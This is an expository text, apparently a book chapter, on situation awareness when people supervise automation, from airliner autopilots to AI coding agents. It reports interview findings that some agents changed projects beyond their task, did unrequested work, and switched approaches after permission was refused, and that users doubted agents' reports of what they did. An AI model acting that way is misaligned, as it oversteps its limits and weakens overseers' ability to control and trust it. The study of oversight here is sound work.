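| The state of the search in the morning | Most new recipes will be variations on the early cut | The agents will have tested far fewer recipes |
| The result of the full training run | The winning recipe will do worse than her old one | The winning recipe will have a better chance of beating her old one |

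Someone can be good at one of these and bad at another. A chess player facing a much stronger opponent can predict that she will lose, but not which moves will beat her. The researcher could have the opposite problem. If she read the agents' queue, she would know the next twenty runs exactly, but might not realize that they were leading to a bad recipe.

Predictions usually get harder the further ahead they reach, but a distant outcome is sometimes easier to predict than a near one. The researcher can't predict at eleven what the agents will do at four in the morning, because that depends on dozens of scores that don't exist yet. She may still be able to predict how the full run will turn out weeks later, because that depends mostly on a flaw in the one-hour test, which won't change overnight.

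Predicting how a system will respond to an intervention takes more knowledge than predicting what it will do if left alone. For example, the researcher might correctly foresee that the agents will keep cutting the learning rate earlier, and forbid any cut in the first half of a run. She expects them to return to ordinary recipes. Instead, they find that smaller batches also improve scores in a one-hour test, and spend the night trying those.

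Interventions also make predictions hard to check. If she stops the search at eleven, nobody will find out what it would have produced by morning.

### Wiener's three questions

Earl Wiener studied how pilots worked with automated airliners in the 1980s. Nadine Sarter and David Woods report in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993) that he liked to say the three most common questions in a highly automated cockpit were "what is it doing?", "why is it doing that?" and "what will it do next?" They added a fourth, "how in the world did we get into that mode?"

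The first question is closest to perception, because a pilot can often answer it by reading the autopilot's current settings. But the display may show only an abbreviation, which is no help to a pilot who doesn't know what it stands for or what the autopilot does in that setting. Sarter and Woods describe such indications as raw data that the pilot has to interpret, so answering even this question can require comprehension.

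A person who asks "Why is it doing that?" wants to know the cause of the machine's behaviour. Knowing the cause is only part of comprehension (Level 2), which is about understanding what the situation means for the person's goals. A pilot may know why the aircraft has levelled off without realising that it will now be too high to land.

Answering "What will it do next?" requires projection, but only of the machine's next action. A pilot who can answer it may still not know where the aircraft will be in five minutes, or what will happen if she disconnects the autopilot. The fourth question is about the past, so it has no corresponding level of situation awareness, although the answer may improve the pilot's mental model.

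*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) gives a longer list of pilots' questions and complaints. One of them, "How do I stop this machine from doing this?", fills part of the gap, because a pilot can't answer it without predicting the effect of her own actions.

Wiener also surveyed pilots of the Boeing 757. Sarter and Woods report that about 55% of those with more than a year's experience on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. About 20% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand.

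### Modes and mode errors

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine behaves and what it does with a given input. A mode error happens when someone does the right thing for one mode while the machine is in another, such as pressing the usual keys for a password with caps lock on.

Unlike simple machines, an airliner's autopilot can change mode without being told to, for instance when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or is about to fly too slowly. Pilots therefore need what Sarter and Woods call mode awareness, the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does. Automatic mode changes also make a new kind of error possible, in which the pilot fails to respond to the change.

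Sarter and Woods give the example of a 1990 crash at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. At that point, unlike at most other times, the selection also switched the autopilot to a mode that idled the engines and maintained airspeed by descending. In their account, the crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

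An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its supervisor did not expect. Woods and Sarter, drawing on a 1997 chapter they wrote with Charles Billings, explain that the problem starts well before anyone notices it. A pilot makes a wrong input or misses a change of mode, and from then on she is wrong about what the automation is set up to do. Nothing looks wrong until the aircraft flies past the point where she expected it to start descending. Crews usually discover the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, so they may have little time to recover.

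Woods and Sarter found that a machine is most likely to surprise its users when it acts without being instructed just beforehand, their mental models of it have gaps, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

### What pilots could not predict

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Pilots described cases in which the flight management system, the computer that can plan and fly a route, had surprised them. In 25 reports, the pilots could not picture the descent path the computer calculated, so they sometimes failed to anticipate or understand what it did. Another 28 reports were about mode changes that the pilots had not commanded.

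Air traffic control told one crew to level off at a lower altitude than planned. The crew did not enter the new altitude in the computer, and they waited for a descent that did not begin. The aircraft's speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before they started the descent themselves. Under the computer's control, the aircraft then descended at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path.

Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to report were probably more likely to do so. The survey is therefore better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur than of how common they are.

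In a second study, 20 airline pilots each flew an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours' experience with automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training for one. Sarter and Woods built problems into the flight and asked questions during its quieter phases. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse when they had to predict what the automation would do.

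Before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. The automatic throttle still controls the engines at that speed, so if a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting it, the levers will move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out disconnecting the throttle. One of the four who included it thought it was standard procedure and didn't know what it was for.

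Only five pilots named both main mode indications that would appear during take-off. Five knew when the mode for abandoning a landing would become available. The researchers also asked what would happen if a pilot selected too steep a climb in vertical-speed mode, in which the autopilot holds a chosen rate of climb or descent. Nine of the 14 experienced pilots, but none of the six trainees, knew that the autopilot would switch to another mode to keep a safe airspeed.

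Most of these questions have the same answer on every flight, so they test pilots' mental models more directly than their projection of a particular situation. A pilot with the wrong mental model is unlikely to predict correctly what the machine will do, but having the right one isn't always enough. After the flight, three pilots could describe how the automatic throttle behaved during take-off, but they had not used that knowledge when asked how to abandon a take-off.

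Some of the problems began with perception. When the researchers simulated the loss of the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, the related symbols disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at the display.

### The Strasbourg crash

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a mountain in darkness and cloud about ten nautical miles from the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) reconstructs the flight almost second by second.

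The crew had planned a different approach but changed their minds when the controller warned them of a delay. While briefing the new approach, the captain correctly converted the 5.5% slope on the chart into a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

A pilot could set the A320 autopilot's descent as an angle or a vertical speed, and the same small window showed both. In angle mode, 3.3 meant 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet per minute at normal approach speed. In vertical-speed mode, almost the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute. Sarter and Woods criticised a display of this kind in their 1993 report because pilots had to check the mode separately to know what the number meant.

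The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit the mountain about a minute after leaving level flight. According to the report's chapter of findings, *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993), the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical-speed mode.

Investigators could not establish why. The captain may have meant to enter an angle but forgotten to change the mode, or pressed the wrong button. He may have meant to use vertical speed but absent-mindedly entered the number from his briefing. Or he may have done everything correctly, and a faulty button or a corrupted value may have produced the wrong command. The Commission of Investigation thought this last explanation very improbable but did not rule it out. It called a misunderstanding involving the mode "quite probable". Endsley's presentation to the Royal Aeronautical Society, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, lists the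 crash as a "possible" mode awareness error.

Only the first explanation is strictly a mode error, but in all three the crew expected a gentle descent, got one about four times as steep, and did not correct it. The vertical speed indicator had reached the end of its scale and turned amber. The captain noticed that the aircraft was gaining speed and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why it was speeding up. The aircraft was already about 550 feet below the minimum height when it was nine nautical miles from the radio beacon they were flying towards, and neither pilot compared its height with the minimum.

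Sixteen seconds before the impact, the captain said they would have to watch that "it doesn't descend". The Commission infers that he did not know how fast they were descending, because otherwise he would have reacted at once. The inference is plausible, but it is also the kind of circular reasoning that critics of situation awareness object to.

The same crew projected their horizontal path fairly well. About a minute and a half before the crash, the co-pilot correctly warned that the captain was turning too tightly to line up with the approach, and he was still tracking their alignment seconds before the impact. Correcting the turn probably took attention away from the descent, so the accurate horizontal projection may have contributed to the crew's failure to project their descent.

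The aircraft also had no system to warn of approaching ground, and the pilots had only 162 and 61 hours of experience on the A320. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* quotes the Commission of Investigation's view that the design of the autopilot controls could have contributed to the accident. The Commission notes in its recommendations that the French regulator told airlines within a month about the risk of confusing the two modes. It also recommended showing the target in unambiguous units and repeating it on the pilot's main display. Airbus has since changed the interface, according to Flight International.

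### Agents without a list of modes

Engineers can list an autopilot's modes and what makes it switch between them, and they can describe a pilot's mental model in the same way. Rushby explains in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* that a computer can then search for every scenario in which the two descriptions diverge. Each divergence is a potential surprise that designers can remove or train pilots to expect.

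Nobody can write such a list for an AI agent. Many coding agents have a few modes, such as one in which they ask permission before changing a file and one in which they don't. But these modes determine only what an agent may do without asking. What it will do depends on the wording of its instructions, the files it has read, the results so far and often chance, since the same agent can respond differently to the same request.

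A pilot can, in principle, look up what the autopilot will do, but the researcher has no manual that tells her which recipe her agents will try next. By learning their habits and what they are trying to achieve, she may be able to predict the general direction of the search, though the individual steps will be harder to predict.

### Relying on the agent's plan

Developers can also ask an agent what it intends to do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervised coding agents. Many put a lot of work into drafting a plan with the agent before it started, then relied heavily on that plan when reviewing the work, treating it as a faithful guide to what the agent had done. One developer looked at the plan and the final result and said of the agent, "I don't care what it does in between."

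The participants rarely watched agents at work. Some noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long.

Dhanorkar and colleagues did not compare plans with agents' actions, so they can't say how often this trust was misplaced. Some participants had reason to doubt it. One said an agent would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. Another found that after half an hour or an hour, an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for.

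Relying on plans may have worked well enough because the tasks were small. A plan for a whole night's work leaves an agent many more decisions to make along the way than a plan for ten minutes' work. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. The study is therefore better evidence of experienced users' habit of relying on plans than of how closely current agents follow them.

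An agent can follow its plan exactly and still surprise its supervisor. The researcher's agents might have an accurate plan for the night, such as "Try earlier cuts to the learning rate and keep whatever scores best." She would know from the plan what the agents will do, but she would still have to work out that the best-scoring recipe will fail in the full run.

The effects of interventions were also hard to predict. One developer said that correcting an agent that had gone wrong did not help, so the developer would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Stopping an agent wastes work, but the effect is usually easier to predict than the effect of correcting it.

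### Saying yes or no to an agent

When an agent asks for permission, its supervisor has to predict what will happen if she agrees and if she refuses. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied these decisions in *Let the Agent Do It?* by interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115.

One interviewee approved an action, and the agent then did something different from what they expected. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed other projects too. Its permissions allowed those changes, but they went beyond the task.

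Refusing a request could have equally unpredictable effects. The interviewee whose approval had led to something unexpected also described refusing several requests from an agent during debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the limits they had set. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach. Without that distinction, a supervisor may expect a refusal to stop something that the agent will then do another way.

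In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood how their agents behaved, yet 62.6% doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. At least 41 of the 115 respondents must have said both. The two answers can be consistent, because someone can understand how agents generally work and still distrust a particular report. But Salerno and colleagues point out that people tend to overrate their own understanding.

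They discuss these doubts under the heading of limits to "anticipation and visibility", but the 62.6% figure is about visibility, the perception of what an agent is doing now. Their evidence about anticipation comes from a few interviewees' recollections, which show that agents surprise experienced users but not how often. The two problems are connected, because it is hard to predict what an agent will do next without knowing what it is doing now. One interviewee said that nobody could really see what an agent's sub-agents (helpers that it starts and directs itself) were doing.

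Of the 107 respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 63.6% said they looked more carefully at a request they had not expected. This is a sensible habit, but it only helps people who have expectations. If the researcher goes home without any idea of what her agents are likely to try, none of their requests will seem odd to her.

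## How awareness is measured by asking questions

A supervisor who has lost track of her agents may still feel confident, like the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment who were confident in faulty code. To measure her awareness, someone has to ask her about the situation itself and check her answers.

The best-known way to measure awareness by asking questions is SAGAT, which Endsley introduced in 1988. When de Winter and colleagues searched Google Scholar in August 2018, they found 1,850 papers that mentioned it. SART, a scale on which people rate their own awareness, appeared in 708. SPAM, in which people answer questions with the displays still visible, appeared in 367.

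### Freezing the simulation

Researchers first list what the operator needs to know by interviewing experienced people about their goals, the decisions each goal involves and the information each decision depends on. For example, one goal of the researcher running the overnight search is to find a recipe for the full training run. To decide whether to let the agents continue, she needs to know how many runs have crashed (perception), whether the scores are a fair guide to a full run (comprehension) and what the agents are likely to achieve by morning (projection).

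The researchers then turn these needs into probes. Each probe must have an answer that someone can check, which rules out questions such as "Do you understand the results?"

Participants do the job in a simulator. For the overnight search, a laboratory could record the agents' work on a real night and replay it in an hour. At random moments, the experimenters freeze the replay, blank the screens and ask their probes. The random timing stops participants from preparing, and the blank screens force them to answer from what they already know. In the usual protocol, participants have three to five practice trials. The experimenters then wait at least three minutes before the first freeze and leave three to six minutes between freezes. They ask about 10 to 15 probes each time and resume the simulation within two minutes.

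Finally, the experimenters score the answers against the simulator's record. The record shows how many runs had crashed at the freeze, but not what the runs' scores meant, so experts have to agree on the answers to comprehension probes in advance. For projection probes, the experimenters check the answers against what happened later in the recording. A recording can't show what would have happened if the participant had stepped in, so probes about interventions need a simulator that can make the change and continue from there.

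### Six probes and two screens

Suppose two participants watch the same replay. One sees the raw logs and the other sees a summary written by the agents. The experimenters freeze the replay when its clock shows eleven at night and ask six probes:

| Level | Probe | True answer | Accepted answers | Participant with raw logs | Participant with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many runs have crashed? | 14 | 11 to 17 | 8 (wrong) | 14 (right) |
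| Perception | What is the best score so far? | 61.4 | 60.9 to 61.9 | 61.5 (right) | 61.4 (right) |
| Comprehension | Which change explains most of the improvement: learning rate, data mixture or batch size? | Learning rate | Exact answer | Learning rate (right) | Data mixture (wrong) |
| Comprehension | Are the top scores a fair guide to the full run? | No | Exact answer | No (right) | Yes (wrong) |
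| Projection | How many runs will finish in the next hour? | 8 | 6 to 10 | 7 (right) | 8 (right) |
| Projection | What will the best score be at six in the morning? | 63.0 | 62.5 to 63.5 | 62.0 (wrong) | 62.9 (right) |

Both participants scored four out of six. The participant with the logs got one perception probe, both comprehension probes and one projection probe right. The participant with the summary got both perception probes and both projection probes right, but neither comprehension probe. Her summary listed the crashes and the queue of runs, and included a chart of the best score that she could extend to morning. It also wrongly attributed the improvement to the data mixture, and she believed it.

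The participant with the logs has a reason to stop the search, while the participant with the summary would probably let it run. Researchers who compared only the totals would miss this difference and conclude that the two screens were equally good.

Two probes per level from a single freeze are weak evidence of a person's awareness, especially when one is a yes-or-no question that a guess will get right half the time. Researchers therefore average over many freezes and people, and can do so separately for each level. The score also depends on the tolerances, and the participant with the logs would score five if the experimenters accepted any number of crashes from 8 to 20. A sensible tolerance depends on the supervisor's decision, since there is little reason to mark 8 crashes as wrong if the supervisor would do the same thing after 8 as after 14.

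A low score may also result from what the screen shows. Charles Billings makes this point in a commentary in the conference proceedings *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995). He uses Richard Pew's distinction between ideal awareness, which matches the real situation perfectly, attainable awareness, which is the best anyone could achieve with the available information, and the awareness a person actually has. If the logs omitted some of the crashes, even a perfect observer could not have answered "14". Billings suggests that when experts consistently fall short of attainable awareness, the cause is either their training or how the system presents information. When even attainable awareness is too low, the operator isn't getting the necessary information in a usable form.

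### Leaving the displays on

A supervisor may not need to remember how many runs have crashed if she knows where to find the number. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), knowing where to look counts as part of awareness. The experimenters signal that they have a question, and the participant accepts it when she is ready. They then ask it while she keeps working with her displays in view, and time her answer.

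Researchers might ask whether more runs crashed in the past hour than in the hour before. One participant answers in two seconds because she already knew, another in eight because she knows which log to open, and a third in forty because she has to look for the right log. With SAGAT, the second and third participants might both have answered incorrectly, although the second is much better prepared to supervise the search.

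A slow answer can also mean that the participant was busy. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, raises this concern because SPAM scores correlate with workload. Participants can put off a question until they are less busy, so the experimenters may miss the moments when awareness is worst. Because the displays stay in view, a question about crashes may prompt a participant to check a log she would otherwise have ignored.

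### Ratings by the supervisor and by observers

Experimenters using SART ask people for ratings after the task is over. In the short version, people rate the demands on their attention (D), the attention they had available (S) and their understanding of the situation (U), each from 1 to 7. The score is U − (D − S).

Suppose the researcher notices several odd results one night and struggles to explain them. She rates demand at 6, available attention at 5 and understanding at 4, which gives a SART score of 3. On another night she reads a reassuring but mistaken summary, and rates demand at 2, available attention at 5 and understanding at 6. Her score is now 9, though she knows less about what is going on. Automation that makes work less demanding can therefore raise SART scores without making anyone more aware.

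In a 2020 review, Endsley found that most studies comparing SART with SAGAT or SPAM showed no significant correlation. She thinks this is because self-ratings reflect people's confidence and workload. Self-ratings are therefore a poor substitute for probes, but they are a useful addition because supervisors who are confident in their understanding have little reason to check it. Experimenters who collect both can identify people who score badly on the probes but rate themselves highly. They could also ask participants to give a probability with each prediction, to measure more precisely how well confidence matches accuracy.

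Observers, usually trained experts, rate what a person or team does. They might note whether the supervisor checks a suspicious result, asks a colleague about it or warns the person who will use the recipe. Probes can show that she knew about a problem, but not whether she told anyone, which observers can see. Observers may also notice a habit that she is unaware of and so is unlikely to reveal in a self-rating. However, they can't see what a silent person is thinking. In healthcare, where observer ratings are most common, Cooper and colleagues (2013) found that raters tended to agree less about awareness than about other non-technical skills.

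### How well SAGAT and SPAM work

Endsley judged the two techniques partly by their sensitivity, the share of studies in which a technique detected a difference in awareness that researchers had reason to expect, for example between a good display and a bad one. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies. In some of these, researchers departed from the protocol, for instance by asking the probe questions only at the end or by adding all the scores together. SAGAT detected the expected difference in 94% of the 64 studies that had enough participants and in which researchers froze the simulation during the task and analysed each level or probe separately.

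| | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.5% (94% when used as intended) | 64% |
| Average correlation with performance, counting only significant or nearly significant results | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Studies in which asking questions harmed performance or raised workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |

These figures favour SAGAT, which Endsley invented, though the studies come from many research groups. The way the review counted successes is a bigger concern. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, point out that a paper received full marks for predicting performance if at least one of its correlations was positive and statistically significant, however many were not. They add that the sensitivity scores used the same approach.

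This makes success much more likely for a study that runs several tests. Suppose researchers compare a new display with the old one on ten probes, and the new display makes no difference to awareness. If the probes are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Analysing each probe separately is good practice because it shows where awareness fails, but it also gives SAGAT more chances to be counted as successful. The gap between 94% and 64% may therefore exaggerate SAGAT's advantage.

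### How well awareness predicts performance

Bakdash and colleagues calculated how the same scoring affects the evidence about performance. The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, a single test with 24 people has a 41% chance of reaching significance. The chance that at least one of three independent tests does so is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79%. Most papers would therefore receive the top score even though most individual tests would not reach significance.

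Leaving out the non-significant results also inflates the average correlations. With 24 people, a positive correlation has to be about 0.34 or higher to be significant in a one-sided test, so the average of significant positive results from studies of that size can't be lower than that, however small the true correlation is.

Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the 46 papers in this part of the review and found 241 correlations, of which only 117 were positive and significant. The filtered results averaged 0.46, while a model that used all 241 gave an average of 0.29. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 of the papers mentioned 139 further tests between them without giving usable figures, typically because the results were not significant.

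In a meta-analysis, Bakdash (2021) and five co-authors collected 678 correlations between situation awareness and performance from 77 papers and found an average of 0.26. Individual results could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a positive association, which it describes as moderate.

A correlation of 0.26 means that differences in measured awareness account for about 7% of the variation in performance. A designer who shows that a new screen raises SAGAT scores has therefore not shown that people will do the job better with it. The correlation is probably weak partly because a score based on a few probes depends a lot on luck. De Winter and colleagues cite a driving study by Leo Gugerty with 190 participants, in which the correlation was 0.44. They suggest that it was relatively strong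 because Gugerty averaged each person's scores over at least 84 trials.

They also doubt that the stronger correlations always mean much. In one study, SAGAT scores correlated at 0.56 with a test of how well drivers anticipated hazards, but anticipating hazards is close to what the probes measure. In another study, with 89 participants, adding SAGAT to a set of cognitive and other tests did not usefully improve predictions of performance in air traffic control. People with good memories and high general intelligence may simply do well at both the probes and the job.

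Endsley replies that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. This is reasonable, because knowing how many runs have crashed may have no bearing on whether the researcher picks the right recipe. But the review in effect treated a correlation as relevant only if it was significant, so a nonsignificant correlation could never count against the theory. Researchers can avoid this by naming the relevant probes before they see the results.

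### What a freeze may change

De Winter and colleagues argue that SAGAT partly tests memory, because participants may forget things between the freeze and the last question. In one of Gugerty's experiments, drivers forgot where other cars had been while they were reporting the positions, which took 14 seconds. But Endsley found in 1995 that a longer delay made little difference to SAGAT scores, and the 2021 review found no support for a link between those scores and working memory. The results may differ because an exact position is easier to forget than what it meant. A controller may forget an aircraft's altitude but still know that it was about to conflict with another aircraft. If so, delay should lower perception scores more than comprehension scores. Experimenters can limit the effect by keeping freezes short and varying the order of the probes.

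Another objection is that people know more than they can put into words. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking, and may react to a hazard she could not describe afterwards. Endsley has replied that people can often retrieve such knowledge when asked, particularly if they only have to choose from several answers. De Winter and colleagues consider this unproven. The objection matters less for a supervisor who has to explain to colleagues why she stopped a search.

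Probes may also create some of the awareness they are supposed to measure. Sarter and Woods argued in 1995 that a question can prompt people to recall something they weren't thinking about and change what they consider important. A participant who has to say how many runs have crashed will probably watch for crashes after the replay restarts. Experimenters reduce the problem by asking about many things, so that nobody can prepare for all of them, and by giving everyone practice, so that the first real freeze doesn't change people's habits. If they use the same probes to compare two screens, the probes may affect both groups about equally.

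Endsley's main evidence that freezes do no harm is that performance and workload stayed the same in all 11 studies that checked. However, De Winter and colleagues cite an experiment by McGowan and Banbury (2004) in which the interruptions worsened performance. The 11 studies also don't fully resolve Sarter and Woods's objection, because awareness and performance are only weakly related, so probes could make people considerably more aware without affecting how well they do the job. A better test would give some participants their first freeze late in the session and compare their answers with those of people who had already had several.

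Hiding the displays during questioning can lower the scores of people who use them sensibly. De Winter and colleagues describe a study by Walker and colleagues (2009) of teams that planned a task by voice alone, with video or over a data link. SAGAT scores fell as the equipment got better, apparently because people relied more on their screens for information and remembered less of it. Choosing equipment by these scores would have meant rejecting the better equipment.

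This is a serious problem for perception probes, and a good reason to use SPAM for facts that a supervisor can easily look up. It is less serious for comprehension and projection probes. For example, the researcher's screen shows the best score but not whether that score is a fair guide to the full run, so she has to judge that herself. If the agents' summary includes a judgement, she still has to decide whether to believe it.

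De Winter and colleagues also object that a few freezes measure awareness only occasionally, although it changes all the time, which is one reason they prefer eye tracking. More freezes would help but would interrupt the work more often.

### Does "loss of situation awareness" explain an accident?

Accident investigators can't freeze a flight to question the crew, yet they often list poor awareness as a cause. Endsley's *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* cites a 1994 review, also by Endsley, of major airline accidents from 1989 to 1992. The review classed awareness problems as a major cause of 88% of the accidents associated with human error.

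Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, object to explanations of this kind. They argue that some popular concepts in human factors replace one label with another instead of breaking a problem down into things researchers can measure. These concepts are also impossible to disprove, they argue, and people easily stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover. Their main example is complacency, the idea that people come to trust automation too much and stop checking it. Applied to situation awareness, the argument runs as follows:

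1. After an accident, investigators know which facts mattered and can see that the crew did not act on them.
2. They infer that the crew had lost situation awareness.
3. They have no other evidence of what the crew knew.
4. They then say that the crew failed to act because it had lost situation awareness.
5. A cause has to be something more than another name for what it explains.
6. The loss of awareness therefore explains nothing.

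The claim would also be impossible to disprove, because after any accident investigators can find some fact that the crew apparently didn't take in.

The conclusion follows if the third premise is true, but investigators sometimes have other evidence. Endsley describes the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo and entered "R", its identifier on their map, in the flight computer. In the computer's database, "R" stood for a different beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned away from Cali. More than a minute later, the crew noticed that they were off course and spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened. These events show that they had misunderstood what the automation was doing, and investigators could have established this even if the aircraft had landed safely.

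Endsley also writes that there was no indication that the crew had any idea how close they were to the ground. That may well be true, but the evidence is mostly that they said nothing and did not climb in time. The third premise is nearly true here, even though the accident is the same.

The 88% figure, which covers earlier accidents, has some value because the review did not attribute the remaining 12% of human-error accidents to awareness, so the label evidently didn't fit every case. But whoever classifies an accident knows how it ended, which makes it tempting to blame ignorance for whatever the crew failed to do. The figure also lacks a comparison with safe flights. If crews who land safely are often just as confused at some point, then finding confusion before most accidents is weak evidence of what caused them. The figure is better evidence of how often awareness problems appear in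 accounts of accidents than of how many accidents better awareness would have prevented.

In a 1995 volume that Endsley co-edited, Billings had already warned against using situation awareness to explain human error "because of the circularity problem". In *Broken components versus broken systems*, researchers who treat awareness as distributed across people and their equipment give a different reply to a later paper by Dekker. They agree that the concept would be hard to defend if it meant a broken part inside a person, but argue that systems lose awareness, rather than individuals. This shifts the blame away from the crew, but an investigator who infers the system's loss of awareness from the crash alone is still reasoning in a circle.

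Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered Dekker and Hollnagel in 2008 by pointing to a large body of experiments on situation awareness, workload and trust. They argued that researchers can measure each of these separately from performance. They described situation awareness as a continuous diagnosis of the state of a changing world. A diagnosis can be right or wrong whatever happens next, and researchers can check it against the facts.

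This is a good answer for experiments. An experimenter who asks questions during a simulation has evidence of what people know before the outcome is clear, so the third premise is false. Scoring each level separately also breaks the concept into parts researchers can measure, which is what Dekker and Hollnagel asked for. The low correlation with performance helps too, because if awareness were just another name for performance, the correlation would be much higher than 0.26. A measure that picked up only noise would also have a low correlation, but SAGAT seems to keep detecting differences between good and bad displays, which such a measure would not do, even if the 94% figure is too generous.

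The answer doesn't apply to accidents in which nobody has independent evidence of what the crew knew. It also doesn't justify deciding which results are relevant after seeing them, which is why Bakdash and colleagues argue that filtering by significance makes the theory harder to disprove. To answer the charge fully, researchers have to make a prediction that could fail. In the replay of the overnight search, they could predict that participants who call the top scores a fair guide to the full run will let the agents continue, and the others will stop them. If both groups stop the search equally often, that piece of awareness did not affect the decision.

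## Whether automation lowers comprehension and projection

One prediction about situation awareness that could fail is that people will understand less of a situation when a machine handles it for them, and will cope worse when the machine breaks down. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, attribute this out-of-the-loop problem partly to the loss of manual skills that operators no longer practise. The argument about awareness has five premises:

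1. Automation makes people's work more passive, because they watch or approve decisions instead of making them.
2. It changes the feedback they get from the system.
3. It leads them to monitor the system less.
4. These changes weaken their awareness of the situation.
5. People with weaker awareness take longer to recover when the automation fails.

Some of these could be true without the others. The researcher running the overnight search might rarely check on it but still understand it well after ten minutes of careful reading. Or she might lose track of it completely and still recover quickly, because she can stop the agents with one click.

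### Passive work, hidden faults and less monitoring

Automation clearly makes a researcher's work more passive when agents choose the next recipe for her, but whether it also reduces her understanding is less obvious. One reason to expect that it does is the generation effect, the finding that people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. The students who built a game with a coding agent also knew less about their code than those who wrote their own.

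Automation can change feedback by compensating for a fault until it is serious. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the aircraft steady, so the pilot noticed nothing until the autopilot stopped compensating. The jet then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered. The researcher's agents could similarly hide a faulty machine by restarting every run that crashed. The search would continue, and she might never learn of the fault.

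Evidence is mixed on whether automation makes people monitor less. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which participants flew a simulated aircraft while a computer helped them find and attack targets. They always did a separate monitoring task themselves, and they responded faster on it when they still had to release the weapon than when the computer did that too. Keeping that one decision apparently made them more alert, even though full automation left them with less to do.

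Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes an experiment in which 40 students monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks by hand. Students who scored high on a questionnaire measuring their tendency toward complacency were worse at monitoring. But they were also worse at one of the manual tasks, keeping a marker on target, and scores on the questionnaire were closely related to how often students had lapses of attention in daily life. The high scorers may have been less attentive in general, with or without automation.

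In another experiment in Gawron's review, a third of pilots kept using an automated aid throughout a period when it was failing. Students in an earlier version used the aid much less, with only 35% using it under normal conditions. When Jones and Endsley examined why pilots had failed to monitor something, they found that the most common reason was distraction by another task. Distraction is a different problem from trusting the automation too much, though a supervisor who trusts her system may be more willing to take on other tasks.

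In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley describes an "automation conundrum" in which, as designers make a system more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware and less likely to be able to take over when they have to. If the previous fifty nights had all gone well, the researcher would have little reason to check at eleven.

### A navigation aid that failed

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris published the experiment that researchers most often cite for the whole argument. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, an AI program that follows rules taken from human specialists. Their control ranged from making every decision to leaving all of them to the program. Then the program failed, and they had to decide without it.

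Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. In Endsley's later summary of the results, comprehension fell under automation but perception did not. Participants using the program knew the facts on the screen as well as people who navigated unaided, but understood less well what those facts meant for their goals. The summary includes no result for projection, so the experiment supports only the claim about comprehension.

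Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive work was the most likely cause. The results fit this explanation, because people who had stopped monitoring, or whose screen hid the facts, should have done worse on perception too. But the decisions could also have been slower because people who have been accepting a program's choices may need a moment to start making their own, even if they understand the situation perfectly.

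### When automated decisions improved comprehension

Endsley and Kaber's next experiment gave almost the opposite result. They described it in 1997 and at greater length in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999).

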